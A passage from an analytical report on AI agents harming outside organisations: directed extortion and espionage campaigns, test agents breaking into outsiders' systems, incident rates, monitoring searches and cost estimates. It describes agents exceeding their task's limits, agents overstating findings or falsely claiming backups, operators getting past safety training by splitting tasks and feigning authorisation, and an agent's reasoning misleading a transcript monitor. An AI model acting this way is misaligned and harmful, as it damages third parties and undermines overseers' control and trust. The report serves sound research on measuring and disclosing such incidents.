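Unreported cases are more likely to be minor than serious, because a company that can't operate for two weeks finds it hard to keep quiet. But serious cases can still go unreported. If half of them became public (an invented figure), there would be a 1 in 8 chance of hearing about none of three serious cases. Data leaks are probably the easiest to miss, since a company that still has its data may not know that someone else has it too.

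Publicity can also make the harm look worse than it was. Crane's post spread widely while the data still seemed to be lost, and anyone who stopped following the story that weekend would have believed that an AI agent had permanently erased three months of bookings.

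## Attacks in which people supply the strategy and agents do the work

No agent acting without human direction has clearly done serious damage to an outsider so far. If that is because such agents lack strategy, agents with the same technical skill should be able to do much more harm when a person supplies the strategy. Criminals and spies have been using agents this way since at least 2025, so their attacks are a rough test of the idea.

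### Two campaigns from 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and the report's summary mentions occasional higher ones. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid, how many attempts failed or what share of the work the agent did.

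The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions on which methods to prefer and how to prioritise victims, and claimed in it that the work was authorised security testing. The agent then looked for exposed systems, broke in and copied data.

The agent also did work that looks strategic. It studied victims' finances to decide how much to demand, wrote the ransom notes, and drew up "profit plans" that compared extortion with selling the data. Anthropic concluded that the agent had made "both tactical and strategic decisions". But the agent hadn't made the decision to go into extortion, and once somebody has made it, pricing a ransom is a narrow task.

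Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attacks by a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, so most of the attempts apparently failed.

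Agents did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets. Anthropic estimates that people then made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. They approved the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

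The agents frequently overstated their findings and sometimes made things up. They claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check the results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

To get around the model's safety training, the operators split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the agents that they were working for a security firm. Each agent therefore had a short, narrow job and a false reason to think it was allowed. The test agents that attacked real companies in 2026 were in a similar position, except that nobody had meant them to reach a real victim. Only the operators knew the long-term plan, and outside their heads it existed only in the software that saved progress between sessions. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its access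 to other teams, which could continue spying after the agents had finished.

### Larger losses in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the largest thefts were by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it.

The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers, and posted the data on a public website to press for a ransom. This data loss is large enough to reach the serious level. At an airline, they got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic doesn't say that they copied all the records.

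Other thefts spread through shared software, so the customers whose data was taken did not have to make a mistake themselves. In one, attackers broke into a software provider and used agents to do nearly all the work of extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another, a criminal attacked a different provider and used Claude to help take data from thousands of customer organisations.

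One French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. The activist copied records of party donors and members, tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would also restore the activist's access, and built a search service where anyone could look up people by name. Agents wrote much of the software, but the choice of victims and the use of their data served a political aim that no agent had come up with.

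A suspected Russian espionage group was even more selective. It focused on Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. An agent with a bounded task would have little reason to attack a hotel's Wi-Fi provider to reach someone who might stay there.

None of these attackers used Claude models as capable as Mythos 5, which did only moderate damage when it attacked real systems during a test. Better technical skill therefore can't explain why the attackers did more harm.

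Other reports suggest that such attacks are becoming fast and cheap:

- SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* in which agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed technical problems without an operator.
- Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports attacks on more than 1,200 websites, with some successful break-ins costing about $50.
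- Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) reports that Russian hackers stole hundreds of thousands of files from an Israeli company, then used AI to set a $500,000 ransom and negotiate over it.
- IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) relays a security expert's account of an attack that stole and encrypted a company's data in 14 minutes, which nobody has verified.

A ransom demand shows what an attacker hoped to get, not what the victim lost. None of these accounts gives a victim's total costs.

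### An agent that threw away the key

The security company Sysdig recorded two attacks in which the agent's commands show how it worked. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 10 May. An attacker entered through an exposed server and found credentials, which an agent used to reach an internal database and copy it in under two minutes. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the published timestamps span about 69 minutes.

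The agent seems to have improvised its commands. It left itself a note in Chinese that translates as "See what else we can do", and it used passwords that earlier commands had found. It also guessed what the database contained without any evidence of which application the database belonged to. Clark doesn't name a victim or report any loss.

The second attack, in late June, was much more destructive. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that an agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items on a production server, deleted the originals and then deleted whole databases. When a login failed during the attack, the agent found and fixed the fault in 31 seconds.

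The agent then generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and never saved or sent it, so the victim couldn't recover the data even by paying. A competent extortionist would have kept the key. The payment address in the ransom note also appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. The agent may have repeated it from its training data, although the address belongs to a working wallet that the attacker might control. The agent claimed to have backed up the databases before deleting them, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

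In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had still set up the operation, provided the servers and chosen the victim. The agent also had a password for the database server that it hadn't found there and that probably came from an earlier break-in.

The human attacker's strategy got the agent to a valuable target, but the agent's carelessness then left the attacker unable to keep their side of the bargain. This didn't help the victim. As with NotPetya, poor strategy reduced the attacker's gains more than the victim's losses.

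The damage was serious unless the victim had its own backups, and Clark doesn't mention any. Sysdig's evidence is the agent's commands, and the victim hasn't published an account.

### A bot and a second attack

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven software projects on GitHub, including ones run by Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for cryptocurrency donations. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) says in one place that the bot ran its own code in at least four of the projects, and in another that the number was at least six. Datadog says the attack confirmed that its existing defences worked.

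The worst damage was to Trivy, a free tool that thousands of organisations use to check their software for weaknesses. The bot stole a credential and within 19 minutes was using it to change the project. According to Sharma, someone or something then used the credential to hide the project, put an empty one in its place and delete years of releases. A suspicious file also went out through a marketplace for programming add-ons. Aqua Security, which runs Trivy, restored the project and republished the latest version. The damage to Aqua was moderate, near the top of that level.

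It is unclear how much a person steered the bot. BoostSecurity refers to its earlier report on "the user behind hackerbot-claw", so somebody was apparently running it, but the bot may have chosen many of its targets and methods itself.

On 19 March, attackers put credential-stealing malware into official Trivy releases. Microsoft (2026) attributes this to a group called TeamPCP and says the group used access left over from an earlier incident that hadn't been fully cleaned up. BoostSecurity, writing while its investigation was still under way, treated the attack as the return of the same attacker but didn't know how they had got in.

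It seems likely, but isn't confirmed, that the earlier incident was the bot's attack. If so, a ten-day campaign enabled a more dangerous attack less than three weeks later, and the bot didn't need to plan the second one. Anthropic's test agents also stole credentials, but those apparently never reached anyone who wanted to use them.

### Directed and undirected agents compared

| | Agents working for an attacker | Agents acting without direction | What the sources support |
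|---|---|---|---|
| Target choice | People chose valuable victims, or searched widely for weak ones | Agents attacked whatever seemed useful for the task | The difference is documented, but its effect on losses is inferred |
| Persistence | Attackers kept access and passed it on | Some agents left tools or weakened settings, but nobody is known to have used them against the victim | Documented, though few victims have published their own accounts |
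| Use of stolen data | Extortion, sale, publication and attacks on customers | Mostly attempts to finish the task | Well documented |
| Loss to the victim | Serious in at least one case, and probably in others | Moderate at most in the known cases | Larger losses are documented, but strategy as the cause is inferred |

The Russian group chose its targets carefully, but many of the criminals scanned the internet and attacked whatever was exposed. They still found payment cards and passenger records, because ordinary companies hold a lot worth stealing. This weakens the argument that an agent without a human strategist would rarely reach anything valuable.

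The largest difference came after the break-in. An extortionist with the user data Opus 4.7 copied would have contacted the business the same day. This fits the idea that a narrow task protects victims, though nobody has tested this by giving both kinds of agent the same access.

The loss comparison is less secure because there are many more directed attacks to choose from. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity, while only a dozen or so cases of undirected intrusion are known. Suppose every case of either kind had a 1% chance of causing serious damage (an invented figure). The chance of any serious damage in 12 undirected cases would be only about 11%, while about eight of the 832 accounts would be expected to cause serious damage. Anthropic also says it chose the cases in its September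 report because they were the most notable.

Besides supplying strategy, attackers want to do harm, try again after failing, and can run many campaigns. The sources can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effects of skilled planning.

Guru and colleagues offer a clue about which human contributions matter. They scored each account for how concerning its use of AI was, and found that the person's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). The Chinese espionage group got the maximum score but used 30 attack techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. The group stood out because it had organised agents to carry out one stage after another. The score measures concern rather than damage, so this is only indirect evidence about losses.

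Giving the agent more independence also did not reliably make an attack worse. Anthropic's September report calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" and says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. More independence mainly made attacks cheaper and let one person run more of them. The number of attacks can then exceed what people have time to handle. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that some hackers are launching so many AI-based attacks that they don't have time to collect the ransoms.

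### Whether the harm belongs to the attacker

One could object that none of this is evidence about agents, because the agent was only a tool, like a burglar's crowbar. A person decided to extort money from healthcare providers, and would have looked for another tool if Claude hadn't been available.

This is right about blame, because the attackers meant to break in. It would also be wrong to count these losses as damage that agents have done by themselves.

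Unlike a crowbar, an agent given the wrong target can break into it on its own. Agents have used much the same skills against outsiders when nobody wanted them to. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had a key that could have deleted Hugging Face's production machines, and the agent at PocketOS did delete a live database. In June, an attacker's agent deleted databases, which shows how much harm that kind of access can do, whoever is responsible for it.

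The reply is much weaker for extortion and long-term spying, which an agent looking for a flag has no reason to attempt.

The 2025 extortion campaign makes even that protection look less certain. Once the criminal had given it an aim, the agent could set a price and compare ways to make money. So undirected agents may lack a reason to make such plans more than they lack the ability. Some narrow tasks could supply a reason, as when Mythos 5 went looking for cryptocurrency.

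## How often it happens and what it costs

A list of bad cases can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have each published how many security tests they searched and how many went wrong. Their rates differ by a factor of about 1,900.

### Four in 100,000, or eight in 100

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which it thought a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, the agent broke into an outsider's systems.

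6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.00004, or about 4 in 100,000

AISI searched 122 runs and found out-of-scope actions in 10.

10 / 122 ≈ 0.08, or about 8 in 100

AISI also reports how many runs it gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 10 runs, nine were Mythos 5's and one was GPT-5.6 Sol's.

| Runs searched | What counted | Runs that counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | A break-in at an outsider | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
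| AISI, all seven models | Any out-of-scope action | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | Any out-of-scope action | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | Any out-of-scope action | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| AISI, the other five models | Any out-of-scope action | 0 of 44 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such actions, a split this uneven against Mythos 5 would happen by chance about once in 60 times. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

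Much of the gap between Anthropic and AISI may come from what they counted. Anthropic counted break-ins, while AISI counted any action outside the test's limits, such as GPT-5.6 Sol registering accounts with outside companies. The only outsider's system that AISI's agents are known to have broken into is the contained one in which a suspicious member of the public opened the malware. Without that case, AISI's count by Anthropic's definition is 0 in 122 runs. When something happens in none of n runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 2.5% here. It could also be 4 in 100,000, so AISI ran too few tests to show that its agents broke in more often than Anthropic's.

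AISI's agents had internet access in every run, while Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which a model *could* have had it, and Anthropic hasn't said how many did. If, for illustration, only 1 in 100 had a working connection, the six break-ins would have come from about 1,410 runs, and the rate would be 0.4% instead of 0.004%.

AISI's tasks were also hard, and faulty prompts made some of them look impossible. In many of Anthropic's runs, the agent may have found the flag quickly and had no reason to look elsewhere. AISI's rate was also higher because about a third of its runs used Mythos 5. Without those runs, the rate falls to 1 in 79, or 1.3%.

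The rate also depends on how runs are counted. The Claude runs that ended in break-ins each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, but a five-minute run would count equally in the denominator. Four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same business because of the same coincidence of names. Counted by incident, the rate is 3 in 141,006, or about 2 in 100,000. With only three incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 in 100,000.

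The number of harmful runs in the attack on Hugging Face depends heavily on what counts as a run. Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents were on the shared message boards and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack adds about 700 harmful runs if each agent counts as a run, over a hundred times Anthropic's total, but only one if the whole test does. Calculating a rate from either figure would require the total number of agents that OpenAI was testing.

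These rates don't apply to an agent that books travel or fixes code. Anthropic says security tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because they favour agents that persist and find ways around obstacles. An office assistant's rate is probably far lower, but people run them far more often. Most organisations would want to know how often agents harm outsiders in ordinary use, but no developer appears to have published that rate.

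### Searching half a billion records

After finding the fourth Claude case in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. These included its red team's work (attacks on its own systems and models to find weaknesses), training episodes, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as a public web address, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

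Dividing the seven harmful runs by 481 million transcripts gives a rate of about 1 in 69 million. This rate is a poor measure of the risk because many of the transcripts record practice tasks in which the agent had no outsider to harm. Including them makes the risk look lower than it is in tasks where the agent could harm an outsider.

The search is more useful as a check on whether Anthropic had missed anything. It found all four known cases, which would happen only about 6% of the time if it caught half of such cases, so it probably catches more than half. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, and unknown cases may be harder to spot.

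An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a language model reviewer. Anthropic tested another of its monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions when it could see the agent's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic hid the reasoning and left only the actions and their results. It had accepted the agent's argument that its surroundings were simulated. If the reviewer in the big search had the same weakness, it would be most likely to miss the cases in which an agent had convinced itself that harmful actions were acceptable.

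The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder cases. In a separate check of its recent internal tests, Anthropic found that models had exploited mistakes it had made in setting up their test environments, but none had compromised an outside system.

METR (2026) also searched its own tests, and wrote on 31 August that it had no evidence of any agent hacking a third party. It called this an initial scan and didn't say how many runs it covered. Without that number, readers can't tell how rare such hacking is, because finding no cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3% if there were 100 runs, or about 3 in a million if there were a million. METR promised a more detailed update "soon", but doesn't appear to have published one by 5 December 2026. AISI is also rechecking its past tests for behaviour it may have missed.

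These searches make it hard to infer a trend from the dates of disclosure. Most of the test cases became public between July and September 2026, but some of the break-ins had happened in January, April and May. The rush of reports began after OpenAI's disclosure prompted other organisations to look, so its timing reflects when they looked more than when agents started misbehaving.

### Counts from the news and social media

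Several projects try to count AI incidents everywhere, and their totals are much larger. The largest is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It held about 19,660 entries in early December 2026. Very few of the recent entries involve an agent harming an outsider. The others include a South Korean student who used AI to cheat in exams, a fall in the price of bitcoin, and a warning from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service.

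According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort AI-related events into incidents (where harm has happened), hazards (where harm could plausibly happen) and unrelated news. The OECD doesn't independently check the articles, and it acknowledges that its entries probably cover only some of the world's incidents.

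Each entry is a news event, so the total can undercount or overcount incidents. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry about more than 300 incidents. The summer's break-ins appear in at least two entries, one about scrutiny from the US Congress and one about planned European investigations.

The OECD's entry on Congress, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, also contradicts itself. Its summary reports that agents hacked outside companies, but according to the explanation below it, no harm has occurred and the event is a hazard. A count of only the monitor's "incidents" would therefore leave it out.

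The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seem to be getting more attention. This doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, since the share also falls when newspapers write more about AI companies' profits. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also measures what journalists write about, since it sorts the reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, and tracks how coverage shifts among them.

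The AI Incident Database, which also draws heavily on news reports, is smaller. In September 2026 its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page featured entry number 1,697, about a California police officer who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The officer caused the harm, using software that followed his instructions.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argue in *Scheming in the wild* that databases like these over-represent stories with a human victim or a death and miss technical failures. They looked for "scheming", which they define as an AI system secretly pursuing goals that conflict with what its developers or users want. They also counted behaviour that was only secretive or only against the user's wishes.

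They started with 3,391,950 posts on the social network X that mentioned AI alongside a problem or a strong reaction and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model cut these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

| Score out of 9 | Incidents |
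|---|---|
| 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 5 | 516 |

About three-quarters of the 698 incidents scored 5, the lowest score that qualified. A 5 means the post contains clear evidence and scheming or something related is the likelier explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. The only incident to score 8 was the article attacking the matplotlib volunteer, which did minor harm on a scale from minor to catastrophic. The score measures how much an incident looks like scheming rather than how much damage it did. The 698 also include incidents in which agents harmed only their own users, for example by deleting their files.

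A small scoring error could also have a large effect on the count. If Opus 4.6 wrongly passed 1 in 500 of the 183,420 posts, it would add about 370 false reports, or roughly 40% of the 895. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the model against two human experts, and it agreed with their joint verdict slightly better than they agreed with each other. But the check used only 52 posts, far too few to reveal an error that rare. They told the model to pick the lower score when unsure, which should have reduced false reports. The count also misses anyone who had a bad experience but didn't post a screenshot of it on X.

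The study counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7 times, so increased discussion of the subject can't explain all of the growth. Increased use of agents might, but the study has no figure for how many agents were running. If the number of runs also grew about fivefold, the rate of incidents per run didn't change.

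A second count, by the Loss of Control Observatory, continues into the summer and, like the study, has funding from AISI. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's number. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,600 for the year up to late August. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents July as a record, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues had already counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Either July's number was well above 300 or the two counts use different methods, and plotting them as one line would be a mistake.

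METR's much shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 cases by June 2026 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. The stricter test makes each case more informative, but the list includes only cases METR has found, and it covers actions against users' wishes regardless of who was harmed.

A survey could reach victims who never go public, but the companies with the most reason to pay for one sell protection against agents. The wording also matters. If the survey asked "Has your company had a security incident involving an AI agent?", the resulting percentage would count a deleted test file the same as a stolen customer database. The figure would help here only if respondents also said who was harmed and whether a person was directing the agent.

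### What one break-in might cost

None of the organisations that agents entered during the 2026 tests has published what it spent, and no insurer appears to have published a claim from such a case. The public accounts describe the work involved but give no costs. For example, OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check what its models had done in its own network and at Hugging Face and other third parties (OpenAI, 2026).

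One of the few published dollar figures comes from an incident at METR that people caused. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal server when a software flaw silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server, asked an agent running there for its credential, and received it. Over three weeks, the attacker used that one credential to get about $600,000 worth of access to AI models. METR lost no money because the model's developer had given it the credits for free.

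For a contained intrusion by an agent, a rough estimate has to start from the work involved. Let S be the hours that staff spend on the response, F the hours billed by outside investigators, and C the number of credentials to replace. If staff time costs $100 an hour, investigators cost $400 an hour, and each credential takes two staff hours to replace, then

cost = $100 × S + $400 × F + $200 × C

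Every price and quantity here is an assumption, chosen to show the likely scale.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 40 hours, $4,000 | 200 hours, $20,000 | 1,500 hours, $150,000 |
| Outside investigators | None | 100 hours, $40,000 | 1,000 hours, $400,000 |
| Replaced credentials | 10, $2,000 | 50, $10,000 | 500, $100,000 |
| Total | $6,000 | $70,000 | $650,000 |

The low column fits a small firm that handles the problem itself, and even that cost exceeds the $5,000 threshold in US hacking law. The middle column might fit a business like the one Opus 4.7 attacked. The high column is closer to Hugging Face's position, though its actual cost could be well above $650,000.

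Investigators' fees are the largest cost in the middle and high columns, and the victim hires investigators mainly to find out what the intruder did. The agent's developer usually has a record of every command the agent ran, so handing it over promptly could save the victim a lot of money. The saving is smaller if the developer waits months, because the victim may have deleted its own logs by then and be unable to check the developer's account. A cautious victim might hire investigators anyway, since it has little reason to trust the company whose agent broke in.

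The estimate leaves out lost sales, legal advice and the time of the victim's customers. The customers' time can be the largest part of the total. If 100,000 users follow a company's advice to replace their access tokens, and each takes five minutes, they spend more than 8,300 hours between them. That is over five times the staff time in the high column, and it would not appear in the company's accounts.

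These figures give a very rough cost per test run in Anthropic's first search. If three organisations lost $70,000 each, the total would be $210,000, or about $1.50 for each of the 141,006 runs. The low and high columns give about 13 cents and $14 per run. The middle figure happens to be close to the invented $1 per run in the earlier model of expected loss, and it has the same weakness, because one very large loss would swamp it. A less than catastrophic loss could also change the figure a lot. If a criminal had picked up one of the stolen credentials and used it as METR's attacker did, the extra $600,000 would have nearly quadrupled the total.

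### Victims who didn't know

Damage from an unnoticed intrusion goes unrecorded, and at least two of the organisations whose systems Claude models entered learned of the intrusion only from Anthropic. Copying data is harder to notice than deleting it, so the known cases probably include most of the obvious failures but a smaller share of the less noticeable ones, such as an agent reading a database.

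OpenAI says the outsiders affected by its case at Irregular, the testing company, were told about it, but doesn't say whether any of them had already noticed something wrong.

Victims aren't unusually careless in this respect. METR, which studies AI agents, took weeks to spot $600,000 of stolen use, partly because its own tests consume so much that the extra traffic looked normal. OpenAI has acknowledged that early signals could have led it to respond sooner to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises run in 2025 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, in which participants worked through an imagined loss of control at an AI company. The institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the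 same institute in December, Verma (2026) argues that they still lag after the summer's changes.

Before a case can reach the public through its victim, someone has to notice it, trace it to an AI agent and then publish it. In symbols,

known cases = all cases × P(noticed) × P(traced) × P(published)

where each probability applies only to cases that got past the step before. Suppose victims notice half of all intrusions, trace a third of those to an agent, and make half of those public. Then 1 case in 12 becomes known. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but even fairly generous shares multiply into a small number. Tracing may be the hardest step. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days and still couldn't say whose agents they were until OpenAI came forward.

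The number of known break-ins is therefore a minimum. The database totals are not minimums, because they include many entries that have nothing to do with agents or outsiders, and some that may be false.

A developer that searches its own records can skip the first two steps, because it can see what its agents did even if the victim can't. That is how the Claude cases came to light. But the public record is unfair to companies that search and disclose. Anthropic has four known break-in incidents partly because it searched its own records and published what it found, while a developer that never searched would appear to have none. The Loss of Control Observatory wants AI companies to monitor for serious incidents and disclose them, according to The News International. Until most of them do, differences in the number of known incidents will partly reflect how hard each developer has looked.
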